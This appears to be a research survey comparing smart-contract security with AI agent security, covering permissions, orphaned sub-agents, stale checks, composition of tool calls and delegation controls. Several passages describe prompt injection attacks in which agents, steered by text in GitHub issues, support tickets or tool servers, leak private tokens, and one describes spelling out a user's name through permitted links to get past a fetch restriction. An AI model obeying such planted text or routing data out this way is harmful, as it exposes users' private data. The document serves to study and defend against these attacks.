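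Cloudflare did not know about this until August 23, six days after the theft. On a blockchain, anybody can look up who has approved a contract and watch the tokens move. This let Ruaro and colleagues search every approved contract on Ethereum, and it let volunteers rescue NFTs from Magic Eden's old payment processor. Outsiders can't list the companies that have connected a chat agent to their records, or move those records to safety. But this privacy also makes it harder for thieves to pick targets in advance.

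The damage grew with the number of customers, as it does with approvals. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations that the campaign might have affected. The damage could also spread beyond Drift's customers because stolen support cases, unlike a stolen token balance, may contain passwords or access keys to other systems. Larsen and colleagues reported that the thief searched the stolen data for them. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the copied support cases. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

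### Where the likeness fails

Eve can misuse an approval that Alice has given to an honest contract only if the contract's code has a flaw. Ruaro and colleagues confirmed such flaws in only about one in a thousand approved contracts. A reviewer can look for flaws before the contract goes into use, and if there are none, Eve can't create one by sending the contract a cleverly worded message.

In the GitHub demonstration, the attacker only had to leave text where the agent would read it. The tool server worked as intended, and so did GitHub's rule that anyone may open an issue on a public repository. An agent that can access private data and publish may be vulnerable whenever it reads something written by a stranger, and most of the work many agents do involves reading such text.

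Vulnerable agents are hard to count because the same text may not steer an agent on every attempt, and a new model can change the odds without any change to the agent's permissions. Reid and colleagues add that public data on agent failures is scarce, because organizations have little reason to report failures that they discover and contain themselves. The two cases from 2025 can't fill that gap, because the one in which researchers steered the agent had no victim, and nobody had steered the agent in the case with hundreds of victims.

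A user who approves only well-reviewed contracts reduces the risk considerably. Connecting an agent only to well-reviewed tools helps less, because the data those tools return may contain text that steers the agent. Limiting access helps in both cases, since it doesn't depend on spotting the attack.

### Agents that outlive their supervisor

Unlike a leftover token approval, which does nothing until somebody uses it, a leftover agent may keep working. Reid and colleagues describe how this could happen when somebody stops an orchestrator that has started several sub-agents. Unless the system passes the stop signal on, the sub-agents continue their tasks unsupervised and keep their credentials. Reid and colleagues call these sub-agents orphaned instances, but do not cite a recorded incident.

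Closing Magic Eden's marketplace left its approvals in force in much the same way, because the token contracts did not track whether the marketplace was open. A thief still had to find and exploit the old payment processor. Even without an attacker, however, orphaned sub-agents may go on sending messages or changing files for a project that their user believes is over.

Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator shut down its sub-agents whenever it shuts down. This may fail if the orchestrator crashes before it can send the signal, so they also recommend a time limit after which every agent stops on its own. A limit short enough to stop orphaned sub-agents quickly would also interrupt legitimate long tasks. The platform can also cap how many sub-agents run at once and how many calls they make, which limits the damage but doesn't stop the orphans.

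Stopping the agents and cancelling their permissions are separate jobs, and cancelling permissions is harder than it is on a blockchain. A token contract checks the allowance at every transferFrom call, so once the blockchain has processed Alice's cancellation, every later attempt fails. An agent system may check the user's permission only at the start of a task, which may involve dozens of calls over several hours.

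Suppose an agent has permission to pay 40 invoices, and the user withdraws that permission after the tenth payment. If the system checks permission only at the start, the agent pays the other 30. If the payment service checks each time, those 30 payments fail, but the first ten aren't reversed, because the task isn't an atomic transaction. If the orchestrator has already given a sub-agent a separate credential, cancelling the orchestrator's credential may not stop any of the remaining payments. Reid and colleagues therefore say that a change in permission has to interrupt agents that are already running.

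This becomes more difficult when the agents or services belong to different organizations. Surapani and colleagues list as an open question how quickly one organization learns that another has withdrawn a permission. An expiry date solves only part of the problem, because a token may still work after the task is finished or expire halfway through. If it expires early, the agent has to get a new one when the original reason for the permission is no longer on record.

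Asking the user to approve every step again would keep permissions closer to the task. But Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests lead people to choose a broad "remember my approval" setting, which creates another standing permission.

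## Do agents act on checks that are no longer true?

An agent can have exactly the permission it needs and still do harm if something has changed since it checked. In tests, agents readily act on outdated checks, and warning them makes little or no difference. There is much less evidence from real use. Reentrancy is a related problem, but there appears to be no published case of reentrancy in the strict sense affecting an agent.

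### Why two tool calls are not one step

Suppose Alice asks an agent to buy a ticket if it costs $600 or less. The agent looks up the price and gets $500. The model decides that the condition holds and writes a second call to buy the ticket. Before that call reaches the seller, the price rises to $700, and the agent pays it. Both tools worked, and the model reasoned correctly from the price it was given.

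A contract could check the price and buy in one atomic transaction, so nobody could trade in between. An agent's calls are separate requests, and the seller's system keeps running while the model thinks. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of browser agents whose tests include this ticket purchase, reports that one reasoning step typically takes 5 to 15 seconds.

The fault is much older than agents. A program might check that a user is allowed to open the file with a certain name, then open whatever file has that name a moment later. In between, an attacker can make the name point to a different file. Operating systems let programs prevent this by holding a reference to the file itself, or by checking and opening the file in a single operation.

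An agent may also reuse an old tool result instead of checking again, because the result stays in the model's context after the file or page has changed. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) presents a 40-task benchmark for this problem, in which the evidence changes immediately after the agent reads it.

### TOCTOU-Bench

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of stale checks in agents. Lilienthal and Hong started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test suite with simulated banking, travel, office and workplace chat tools. They removed the prompt injection tasks and those that needed only one tool call, which left 66. They then went through the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand and labelled the task vulnerable if a later call depended on something an earlier call had read being unchanged. They labelled 56 tasks (85%) vulnerable.

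That figure shows how often a check could become outdated before the agent acts on it, not how often anything goes wrong. A task that reads a calendar and then adds a meeting could count even if nobody else ever edits the calendar.

Lilienthal and Hong then tried three defences on an agent running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

- **Prompt rewriting.** A model reworded the user's request to encourage single-step actions or a fresh check just before acting. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53. Lilienthal and Hong suspect that the original requests were too explicit to leave much choice of plan.
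- **State monitoring.** GPT-4o read the descriptions of every ordered pair of tools and judged whether the two could form a check and a use. A monitor then looked for those pairs in the agent's calls. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences among the correct solutions, but only 14% among the agent's own plans.
- **Fused tools.** A single tool performed both calls, so the model no longer had to think between them. In the chat environment, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

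With all three defences, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. (This counts runs, so it isn't comparable with the 55 vulnerable plans.)

Fusing tools helped most, but it depends on the monitor to find the pairs to fuse, and the monitor missed most of them. A fused tool also has to make the decision the model used to make between calls, so for Alice's ticket it would need her $600 limit as an input. Even then, a short gap remains between checking the price and completing the sale unless the seller's system does both in one step.

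### Ten browser agents

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents that operate websites, using nine pages they had built and five real sites. The pages changed in three ways:

- **Layout.** A subscription pop-up appears where a button used to be, and the agent's click lands on the pop-up.
- **Information.** A price or stock level changes while the "buy" button stays the same, as with Alice's ticket.
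- **Expiry.** A one-time password runs out before the agent submits it.

All ten agents failed when information changed or a step expired, and seven also failed when the layout changed. The other three aimed their clicks at elements in the page's code instead of at screen coordinates. A click aimed at an element normally fails if the element is gone, whereas a click on a coordinate hits whatever is there now. Targeting an element doesn't help if the button stays the same but the price beside it changes.

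Jiang and colleagues scheduled the changes on the nine built pages, so the results show that agents miss such changes but not how often they occur. Some occur without an attacker, as when an advertisement on the Forbes homepage loads late and covers the place where an agent was about to click.

The researchers then tested two defences on one agent that had failed every case. Adding a warning to its instructions to watch for page updates made no measurable difference. A monitor that recorded changes while the model was planning, and cancelled the action if it found any, prevented every failure in ten runs of each case. The monitor left a gap of about 0.13 seconds in which a change could still go undetected, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning, and added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

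Every test page changed in a way that mattered, so a monitor that cancelled every action would also have earned that perfect score. Jiang and colleagues accept that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can cause unnecessary interruptions. They propose letting an agent submit an action together with a condition, so that the browser carries out the action only if the condition still holds.

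### Checking as part of the action

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested conditions of this kind on a database. Its scripted tests covered sixteen infrastructure operations, such as promoting a data snapshot that has passed validation. Another program changed the data just before the agent's write took effect. Some changes were harmful, such as the snapshot failing validation, and others were harmless, such as a new audit number.

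Unsafe writes occurred in 45.5% of trials both with no check and with a separate check immediately before the write. Five of the eleven test conditions (45.5%) contained a harmful change, so the separate check caught none of them. This is compatible with the browser result because Jiang and colleagues' pages changed while the model was planning, before the final check, whereas Zheng and colleagues forced the change to happen between the check and the write.

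Checks built into the write itself prevented all the unsafe writes in these conditions, but they differed in how much harmless activity they blocked:

| The write goes ahead only if | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | 0 | 100% |
| This record's version is the same | 0 | 80% |
| The facts that make the action safe still hold | 0 | 0% |

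The last rule requires somebody to list the facts. Zheng and colleagues tried five more hazards that were not on the list, and the rule missed all five. The version rule needs no such list, but the software has to remember which version the agent read. When the language models supplied the version number themselves, 4.9% of decisions still led to unsafe writes, because the models sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version. These were small models, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may copy the number more reliably.

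### Approvals that arrive too late

Waiting for approval makes the gap longer. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a test in which one agent session read a file and queued a change for approval. A second session then saved newer content. When the first session's change was approved, it overwrote that content. The software had rechecked who was asking, which file and operation the approval covered, and whether the permission was current, but not whether the file had changed since the first session read it. This was a single run, so it shows only that the failure can happen.

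Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how quickly correct approvals go out of date in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. After eight simulation steps, between 3.4% and 24.7% of them had become wrong through ordinary operation, with no attacker. Their remedy gives each approval a lifetime based on how near the system is to its limit:

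steps an approval lasts ≈ distance from the limit ÷ recent change per step

If a network may lose at most 10% of its data packets, is now losing 6%, and has been changing by about one percentage point per step, an approval lasts four steps. Setting time limits this way reduced the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. A sudden jump can still make an approval invalid sooner than estimated. The experiment used a fixed rule instead of a language model to issue approvals, which kept the effect of delay separate from a model's mistakes.

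### How much research there is

In a July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi found 39 papers on the security of what agents execute. Only two of them, the Lilienthal and Hong study and the browser study, concerned stale checks. Rashidi did not search exhaustively, and the count of two looked low by September, when Zheng and colleagues cited 14 systems that guard or coordinate agents' actions.

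Rashidi connects stale checks with other cases where authorization is "checked once and trusted forever", including permissions that outlast a task and tool descriptions that a client approves only once. He found that the papers on stale checks and those on tool descriptions did not cite each other, although rechecking just before use might help with both problems.

Rashidi also points to a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which he considers the same kind of race. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust it. The flaw is closely related, but Claude Code acted before the check, so no check had gone out of date.

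Newer models still act on outdated information. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes which commands work partway through a task and counts how often agents try the old ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 0.93 times per task and Qwen 3.6 27B 3.67 times. Persistent memory generally helped, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 made slightly more of these attempts with it. The benchmark doesn't measure how much harm the attempts would do.

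### Is a stale check a form of reentrancy?

In both cases, a program acts on an assumption that has stopped being true. In the Uniswap example, the outer sale paid out 3 Y, which the exchange had calculated before the inner sale changed the pool. This was a stale check, and it was also reentrancy because the change came through a call the exchange had made and was still waiting for.

Alice's ticket price can change for reasons unrelated to the tools her agent called. The seller may have raised it for everybody after the lookup finished. A lock would have protected the exchange, but Alice's agent can't lock the seller's prices. Blockchains that use queued messages are a closer comparison, because other people's requests can arrive between steps.

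An agent would suffer reentrancy in the strict sense if a tool or sub-agent called back into it partway through a task and exploited something the agent had not finished updating. No such case has been published, so the parallel is an inference from how the systems are built, though three reports describe something close.

The closest deliberate demonstration used sampling, an MCP feature that let a tool server ask the user's model for text during a tool call. Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, built a malicious server that used these requests to run up the user's costs, influence the later conversation and write a file without the user noticing. This fits the trust definition of reentrancy, since a trusted client called a less trusted server, which called back. But the attack relied on planted instructions, which would have been just as harmful at another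 moment, rather than on a half-finished update.

*Springdrift* (2026) describes an accidental case in a long-running agent system. A sub-agent's tool for asking a person questions sent its prompts to the main agent's input, where they looked like messages from the user. This is a callback into the sub-agent's caller, but the diagnosis comes from the main agent itself, and the paper does not describe damage to unfinished work.

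In the third case, a main agent and its sub-agents interfered with each other when both updated the same task list. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that the developers solved this by removing the sub-agents' task-list tools. The conflict was over shared data, and there is no sign that a callback caused it.

### MCP's replacement for callbacks

The July 2026 version of MCP removed the route Unit 42 had used. A server that needs more information now ends the call and returns its questions. The client gets the answers and makes the same call again. MCP's *Multi-round-trip requests*, a guide for Python developers, calls this "Return, don't call back". The MCP announcement gives reliability and easier scaling as the reasons for the redesign, and does not mention reentrancy.

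Removing the callback creates a wait between two calls, and an answer can become outdated during that wait. The server may also give the client a record of the server's progress to send back with the second call. The Model Context Protocol specification *Multi Round-Trip Requests* tells servers to treat that record as if an attacker controlled it and recommends a short expiry. It warns that these measures do not stop a client from using the same record twice.

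The Python software allows ten minutes for each round by default. For questions it manages itself, it also ties each answer to the question's exact wording. If Alice agreed to a question that mentioned $500, her answer would not count once the question said $700. If the price changed every few seconds, the server would keep asking until the client gave up, by default after ten rounds. The guide advises developers to build questions from the call's own inputs instead of live figures. That would work for Alice if the call included her maximum price.

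### Is obeying a tool's reply like endorsement?

Cecchetti and colleagues use the term "endorsement" for treating information as more trustworthy than its source. An exchange contract does this whenever it lets a stranger's call change its trusted records. In a reentrancy attack, less trusted code calls back into trusted code through a function that endorses the call.

An agent that obeys text in a tool's reply also endorses it, because the agent lets a stranger's words control a call made with the user's authority. This helps explain how the GitHub demonstration could succeed without a flaw in the tool server. Blocking all influence from replies is not an option, because an agent that looks up a price has to let the answer affect what it does.

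The comparison suggests making endorsement an explicit step, and *AgentSys* (2026) describes a system that works this way. A worker agent reads the untrusted reply. If the worker then proposes another tool call, a checker first examines the user's request, the record of earlier calls and the proposed call. The checker never sees the raw reply, but the reply can still influence it indirectly, because the worker that read the reply also writes the proposed call and the stated reason for it.

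But endorsement in a contract happens in a public function whose inputs each have a fixed meaning. A compiler such as SeRIF's can find that function and restrict what happens there. A language model has no equivalent place, because it processes the user's request and a stranger's text in the same way.

Prompt injection also doesn't depend on timing. A second withdrawal is harmless once the contract has updated the balance, but an injected instruction can do damage even when every record is current and no call is unfinished, so locks and fresh checks would not stop it. A filter for injected instructions would not have kept Alice from paying $700 either, because the seller's page contained none.

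## Can permitted tool calls add up to a forbidden result?

An agent can produce a result that nobody permitted even when its information is current and it has valid permission for every call. Suppose a company lets its support agent read customer records and post replies to support tickets. If the agent copies Alice's record into a reply to Bob, it has disclosed her record through two permitted calls. Researchers have produced failures like this in many tests, some with models from 2026. Rules against particular combinations of calls can prevent such failures, but only if somebody thought of the combination and one system can monitor all the calls.

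### The Supabase demonstration

In mid-2025, researchers at General Analysis demonstrated such a failure with Supabase, a database service (summarized in Willison, 2025). In their demonstration, a developer asks the agent in Cursor, a coding tool, to list the latest support tickets, which it fetches through Supabase's MCP server. One ticket, written by an attacker, contains instructions for the agent. The agent follows them, reading a private table of access tokens and adding its contents to the ticket as a new message, which the attacker can read.

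The agent had permission for each of these steps. Supabase can limit each user to certain rows of a table, but the agent used an administrative role that these limits don't cover. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects to the claim that MCP "bypasses" the limits, but accepts that the server ran with higher privileges in the demonstration. The company added that there had been no reported leak of customer data through MCP.

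Supabase had already tried to prevent this by adding text around query results, warning the model not to follow any instructions in the results. It had also experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. Supabase concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and advised developers never to connect an agent to live customer data.

Supabase also recommends a read-only mode, in which the server runs queries as a database user that cannot write. The agent can still read the access tokens, but it can't put them in a ticket. This mode restricts only Supabase's own server, so if the developer also connects an email tool, the agent could email the tokens instead.

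### Willison's three conditions

Willison argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can easily steal data through any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to content that strangers can write, and a way to send information out. GitHub's and Supabase's MCP servers each met all three conditions on their own. More often, users bring the conditions together by connecting tools from different sources. Vendors usually fixed the leaks researchers reported, mostly by blocking the route for sending data out, but no vendor can do this for a set of tools a user has assembled.

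Removing any one of the conditions prevents the theft. Willison considers the agent's ability to send data out the easiest to remove, because an agent that can't read private data or outside content is much less useful. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, which limits the requests ChatGPT can send to other computers. Injected text can still distort ChatGPT's answers in this mode. OpenAI's security chief said the mode isn't meant for everyone, but the lost functionality is worthwhile for people at higher risk.

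Routes for leaking data are easy to overlook. Anthropic allowed Claude's web tool to visit only addresses that came from the user, a search or a page it had already fetched, so that Claude couldn't put private data into an address it wrote itself. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul got around this with a website that offered a separate link for each letter. Claude spelled out the user's name through the links it chose, although every address it visited was permitted. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

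Current models may be much harder to steer. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of auto mode, a setting in which Claude Code screens the agent's actions instead of asking the user to approve each one. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and regards even a 1% failure rate as unacceptable because attackers can keep trying. He also doubts that auto mode could stop a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of a project and steals data when the agent runs it.

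### Combinations without an attacker

Permitted tool calls can add up to a forbidden result even without an attacker or private data. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a request to transfer $2,000 under a limit of $1,000 per transaction. The model refused when it had no tools, but sent $1,000 twice when it had a transfer tool.

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a summary for managers. The agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarizes both and emails the result to a mailing list. Each call is permitted, but together they send the salaries to people who shouldn't have them. The paper also cites ChainFuzzer, a testing tool that found 365 multi-tool vulnerabilities across 19 of 20 real agent applications.

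Two papers prove that checking the parts of a system separately can't rule out a forbidden result when they are combined. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives an example with three capabilities, the third of which is forbidden. One agent has the first capability and another has the second. Neither agent can reach the third alone, but they can reach it by combining the two they have.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that a list of approved agents doesn't solve the problem. Suppose agents A1 and B1 are dangerous together, but A1 is safe with B2 and A2 is safe with B1. A list that allows both safe pairs must include all four agents, so it also allows A1 with B1. These proofs rule out a general guarantee, but they don't measure how often real tools combine dangerously.

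### The likeness to failures between contracts

Composition failures in DeFi also came from assumptions that were not documented in any interface. bZx relied on two exchanges' prices reflecting the wider market. In the Supabase demonstration, the developer's setup depended on an administrative role running only queries the developer wanted. A stranger controlled the price that bZx relied on and, in the demonstration, the ticket text that the agent relied on.

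Reviewing each part separately would probably have missed both problems. The exchanges carried out valid trades, and the database ran valid queries. A reviewer who looks at tools one at a time can reasonably approve one that reads records and another that posts replies.

### Composition closure

A system can instead judge each call by what the agent has already done. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes "composition closure", a set of prohibited combinations of actions that a gateway outside the model enforces. The gateway sorts tools into action types, such as "read" and "send externally", and keeps a history of the types an agent has used during a session. The model can't edit this history or the rules.

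A pair rule prohibits combining two action types in the same session, in either order. A sequence rule prohibits three or more action types in a particular order, even if the agent does other things in between.

Suppose Alice's company doesn't let an agent read a confidential file and send an external email in the same session. The agent may read a file and message a colleague about it. But it may not copy the file into a new document and circulate the copy, because the copy would lack the original's access limits. The company therefore has a pair rule for "read" and "send externally", and a sequence rule for "read, write, send internally". The agent now proposes three actions:

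| Proposed action | History | Breaks the pair rule? | Completes the sequence? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the confidential file | Empty | No | No | Allow |
| Write a new document | Read | No | No | Allow |
| Send the document to a colleague | Read, write | No | Yes | Refuse |

With only the pair rule, the gateway would have allowed all three calls. If the agent had written the document before reading the file, the sequence rule would have allowed the message, since the document couldn't have contained anything from the file. The pair rule is cruder because it stops an agent that has emailed a supplier from reading a confidential file later in the session, even though the earlier email can't have leaked the file.

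### The Composition Soundness theorem

Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome under these assumptions:

- Every prohibited outcome requires some particular pair of action types.
- The rules include at least one such pair for every prohibited outcome.
- The gateway decides on one action at a time.
- The rules stay the same throughout the session.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an agent produced a prohibited outcome. It must have used both types in one of the listed pairs. When it proposed the second, the first was already in the history, so the gateway would have refused it. A similar proof covers sequence rules.

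Deciding on one action at a time keeps the gateway from checking a request against an outdated history. If one sub-agent requests to read a file while another requests to send an email, and the gateway checks both requests against the same empty history, it will allow both.

The second assumption matters most, because the theorem shows that the gateway will enforce a complete list but not that a company's list is complete. The user's declared task can also suspend a pair rule. If Alice asks the agent to send a confidential contract to an outside lawyer, the gateway has to allow both reading and sending, and the theorem no longer covers that pair. A separate check can still limit which files the agent reads. The history also resets each session, so an agent could read a file in one session and send it in the next.

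### What the tests found

Muruaga tested composition closure together with the gateway's other checks, which include comparing each action with the user's declared task. The main tests used InjecAgent, a collection of simulated attacks, and AgentDojo, the suite Lilienthal and Hong took their tasks from.

| Test | Type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Stealing data | 100% | 0% |
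| InjecAgent | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo | Sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Composition closure works best against theft, which normally takes at least two steps. When Muruaga removed one pair from the InjecAgent rules, the success rate for data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. Most of the direct harm that got through came from single actions within the agent's permissions, so there was no combination to prohibit. The comparison with the user's task produced the large falls in destruction and manipulation.

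The gateway also blocked useful work. Across 949 combinations of a task and an attack in AgentDojo, the share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. Banking tasks had the largest drop, from 68.8% to 50.0% when the gateway refused all such actions.

In these AgentDojo attack tests, the software inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the model had obeyed completely, instead of trying to trick the model. The tests measure whether the gateway stops the attack when the model fails, so the result shouldn't change much with a better or worse model. They don't measure how often a model would make the call.

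It also leaves out attackers who spread their calls over a long session or change tactics when the gateway refuses. Muruaga designed a further 23 attacks to probe the system, but nobody else designed any. Muruaga also wrote the rules for each test area, so the zeros don't show how the gateway would handle an outcome that nobody had considered.

### Who writes the list?

The main objection to composition closure is that someone has to list the forbidden combinations in advance. Muruaga replies that the list grows with the number of outcomes a company wants to prevent, not with the number of tools. AgentDojo's office tests have 32 tools, which can form 496 pairs. Sorting the tools into eight action types leaves 28 pairs, and the rules prohibited seven of those, plus eight sequences.

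This makes the list manageable, but broad action types lose information. In another benchmark, 60 of 200 "stealthy" attacks succeeded because the classifier had labelled two data export tools as "write", so the rule against reading data and then sending it externally didn't apply. In AgentDojo, 14 of the 18 attacks that got past the gateway used an action type that the user's own task also needed. For example, the gateway treats an unwanted calendar entry like any other "write".

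Pair rules also don't count repetitions, so they wouldn't stop the two $1,000 transfers. Muruaga's system has a separate limit on irreversible actions. In one test with the limit set to two, it blocked a third transfer, but that limit would have allowed both $1,000 transfers.

Muruaga also offers a coverage score, the share of identified harmful outcomes that have a matching combination in the rules. The office rules scored perfectly, yet four file-deletion attacks succeeded because no rule prohibited reading and then deleting. The score excludes outcomes missing from the company's list. Muruaga accepts that the method relies on expert judgment but points out that every system of written access rules does too.

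ChainCaps tracks data instead of listing combinations. Each piece of data carries a list of places it may go, and anything made from two pieces may go only where both could. If salaries may appear only on the user's screen, the same applies to a summary that draws on them, so the system blocks the email. In tests with five models, this cut the success rate of attacks from 25–68% to 0–4.8%.

Somebody still has to describe what each tool reads and where it can send data. In a separate test, the system blocked every attack when experts wrote the descriptions, but with naive descriptions it blocked only 27.3% of attacks and let half of the legitimate tasks finish.

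Other systems have a model write the policy or make enforcement more reliable. In *Sapien* (2026), a language model writes a policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent starts work. This saves labor, but the model may misjudge what the task needs. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each call against the earlier ones and includes a proof that the checker applies its policy correctly. In one set of tests, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the policy prohibited, and guarded agents made none. As with Muruaga's theorem, the proof doesn't help if the policy is missing a rule.

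### When nobody sees the whole task

A gateway can compare a call only with the calls it has a record of. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes rules that cover several agents and tools, but a single monitor has to collect the events. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* notes that a monitor that reads every agent's context could treat the agents as one, but that in practice the agents may belong to different parties with their own safety systems.

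*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies a system with no orchestrator. Each agent receives the original task and the results so far, does part of the task, and passes the rest to another agent of its choice. No agent has an overall plan or can see what will happen later.

The researchers gave teams of four agents puzzles in which each agent held only some of the necessary facts, then made one agent malicious. With OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, the malicious agent took part in about 70% of runs. In those runs, it could:

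- make the team fail every puzzle it would otherwise have solved;
- increase the number of tokens used, the units of text that models process, by up to 7.7 times;
- extract up to 94% of the relevant past tasks in another agent's memory.

The last attack is closest to the leak of Alice's record. An agent is allowed to consult its memory and to answer another agent's question, but doing both can disclose somebody else's work. The same model revealed only 1% of its system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer. Laws and colleagues think this is because it was trained to refuse such requests. It had apparently not learned to protect its record of past tasks in the same way.

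Their defense creates a record that the user can check afterwards. Each agent signs its message and includes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the message before it. Nobody can alter an honest agent's message or remove it from the middle of the chain without breaking a signature or a link. The user receives the whole chain and can pass it to an auditor, which checks the signatures and uses a language model to look for suspicious behavior.

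The auditor identified the malicious agent in 98% of attacks on average, although for four of the 13 attack types it could only narrow the blame to two agents. That figure depends on favorable conditions. The language model was told that exactly one agent was malicious and that it had to name one, so the test didn't measure false accusations. The malicious agents also didn't collude.

The signed chain shows the user what the agents told one another, but only after the task ends or misses its deadline. It doesn't necessarily record the tool calls behind each message. An agent could read a database, post the contents elsewhere and report only an ordinary result to the next agent.

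Smart contracts leave a more complete record than agents do. Investigators could reconstruct the bZx attacks call by call from the public blockchain, without anyone's cooperation. An agent's calls are scattered across private logs. One company's log may show a valid read and another's a valid reply, but only whoever runs the agent has a record connecting the two.

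## Which remedies from contracts carry over to agents?

Contract programmers and language designers have developed four kinds of remedy that could also limit agents: passing on less authority at each step, letting a permission work only once, keeping untrusted data from controlling what a program does, and undoing the result. Developers have built versions of all four for agents. The first three carry over fairly well if software outside the model enforces them. Undoing the result carries over badly because agents mostly change systems that their developers don't control. Most tests so far have used simulated tools or scripted agents.

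### Attenuation along a chain of agents

Attenuation means that a delegate receives no more authority than the delegator has, and usually less. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, turns this rule into a formula. In this design, one component, the reasoning plane, decides whether an action may go ahead. Four others carry out the decision in the network, the identity system, the machine the agent runs on and the data store. Before each action, the reasoning plane calculates what the whole chain may do:

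authority of the chain = K₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Each K is the set of unexpired permissions that one link in the chain holds, and ∩ keeps only the permissions that appear in every set. Suppose Alice asks for a summary of her invoices and gives the orchestrator permission only to read those invoices and the company's ledger. The orchestrator calls a finance agent, which calls a ledger agent.

| Agent | Read invoices | Read ledger | Make payments |
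|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finance agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ledger agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whole chain | No | Yes | No |

If a stranger's email leads the orchestrator to request a payment, the request fails because the orchestrator now passes its own limit on with the request, even though the other two agents can make payments for other tasks. In the invoice example from Surapani and colleagues, the payment went through because the orchestrator didn't pass this limit on. Each delegator also signs the permissions it passes on, so a later agent can't remove a limit unnoticed.

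Tallam also requires each agent to delegate only a subset of its own permissions. If every agent did so, the last agent's permissions would already be what the formula gives. The formula matters for agents like the finance agent, which already has permissions from another source.

Tallam ran the calculation on 5,000 randomly generated chains of up to six links. The program found the right set of permissions every time and rejected all 5,000 attempts to add one. In a separate speed test, a decision took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average. The agents and the enforcement were simulated, so the tests don't measure how often the rule would stop an attack on a working agent.

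The formula is too strict for some legitimate deputies. Hardy's compiler had to write statistics to a file that its customers couldn't write to. If the customer had been a link in the chain, the compiler could not have overwritten the billing file, but it could not have recorded its statistics either. A service like this has to keep its records under its own authority, outside the customer's chain, and Hardy's capabilities allowed that.

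In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) measured how far attenuation limits the damage. They built a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools and checks every call, and simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could carry out all 8,100 if it had the general credential that agents often share, but only 1.5 on average if the broker limited it to its subtask. They acknowledge that this reduction depends on the size of the simulated environment, so the more useful result is that a sub-agent limited by the broker can't carry out more actions when a company adds tools.

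The broker also ties each token to one program. This might have stopped the thief who stole Drift's tokens and used them from other computers, unless the thief could also have impersonated Drift's systems.

### What current systems support

Dantuluri and Sundi drew up eight requirements for delegation between agents and compared them with the default behavior of existing systems. Three popular frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, met none of them. MCP's authorization rules did better:

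| Requirement | MCP |
|---|---|
| Trace an agent's authority back to a person | Partly |
| Only narrow authority at each delegation | No |
| Tie credentials to the program that holds them | Partly |
| Issue short-lived credentials | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | Partly |
| Make revocation take effect promptly everywhere | Partly |
| Keep a complete record that reveals tampering | No |
| Make authorization decisions outside the model | Partly |

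These ratings are rough. In another comparison in the same paper, MCP gets no credit for replacing keys or for revocation, but some for its records. The "yes" is also generous, since MCP's specification recommends short-lived tokens without requiring them. In both comparisons, MCP has no rule for narrowing authority from one agent to the next.

Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. None of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system, so developers can add the missing controls themselves. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells such controls, but they cite an independent audit that reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph. They also cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without authentication.

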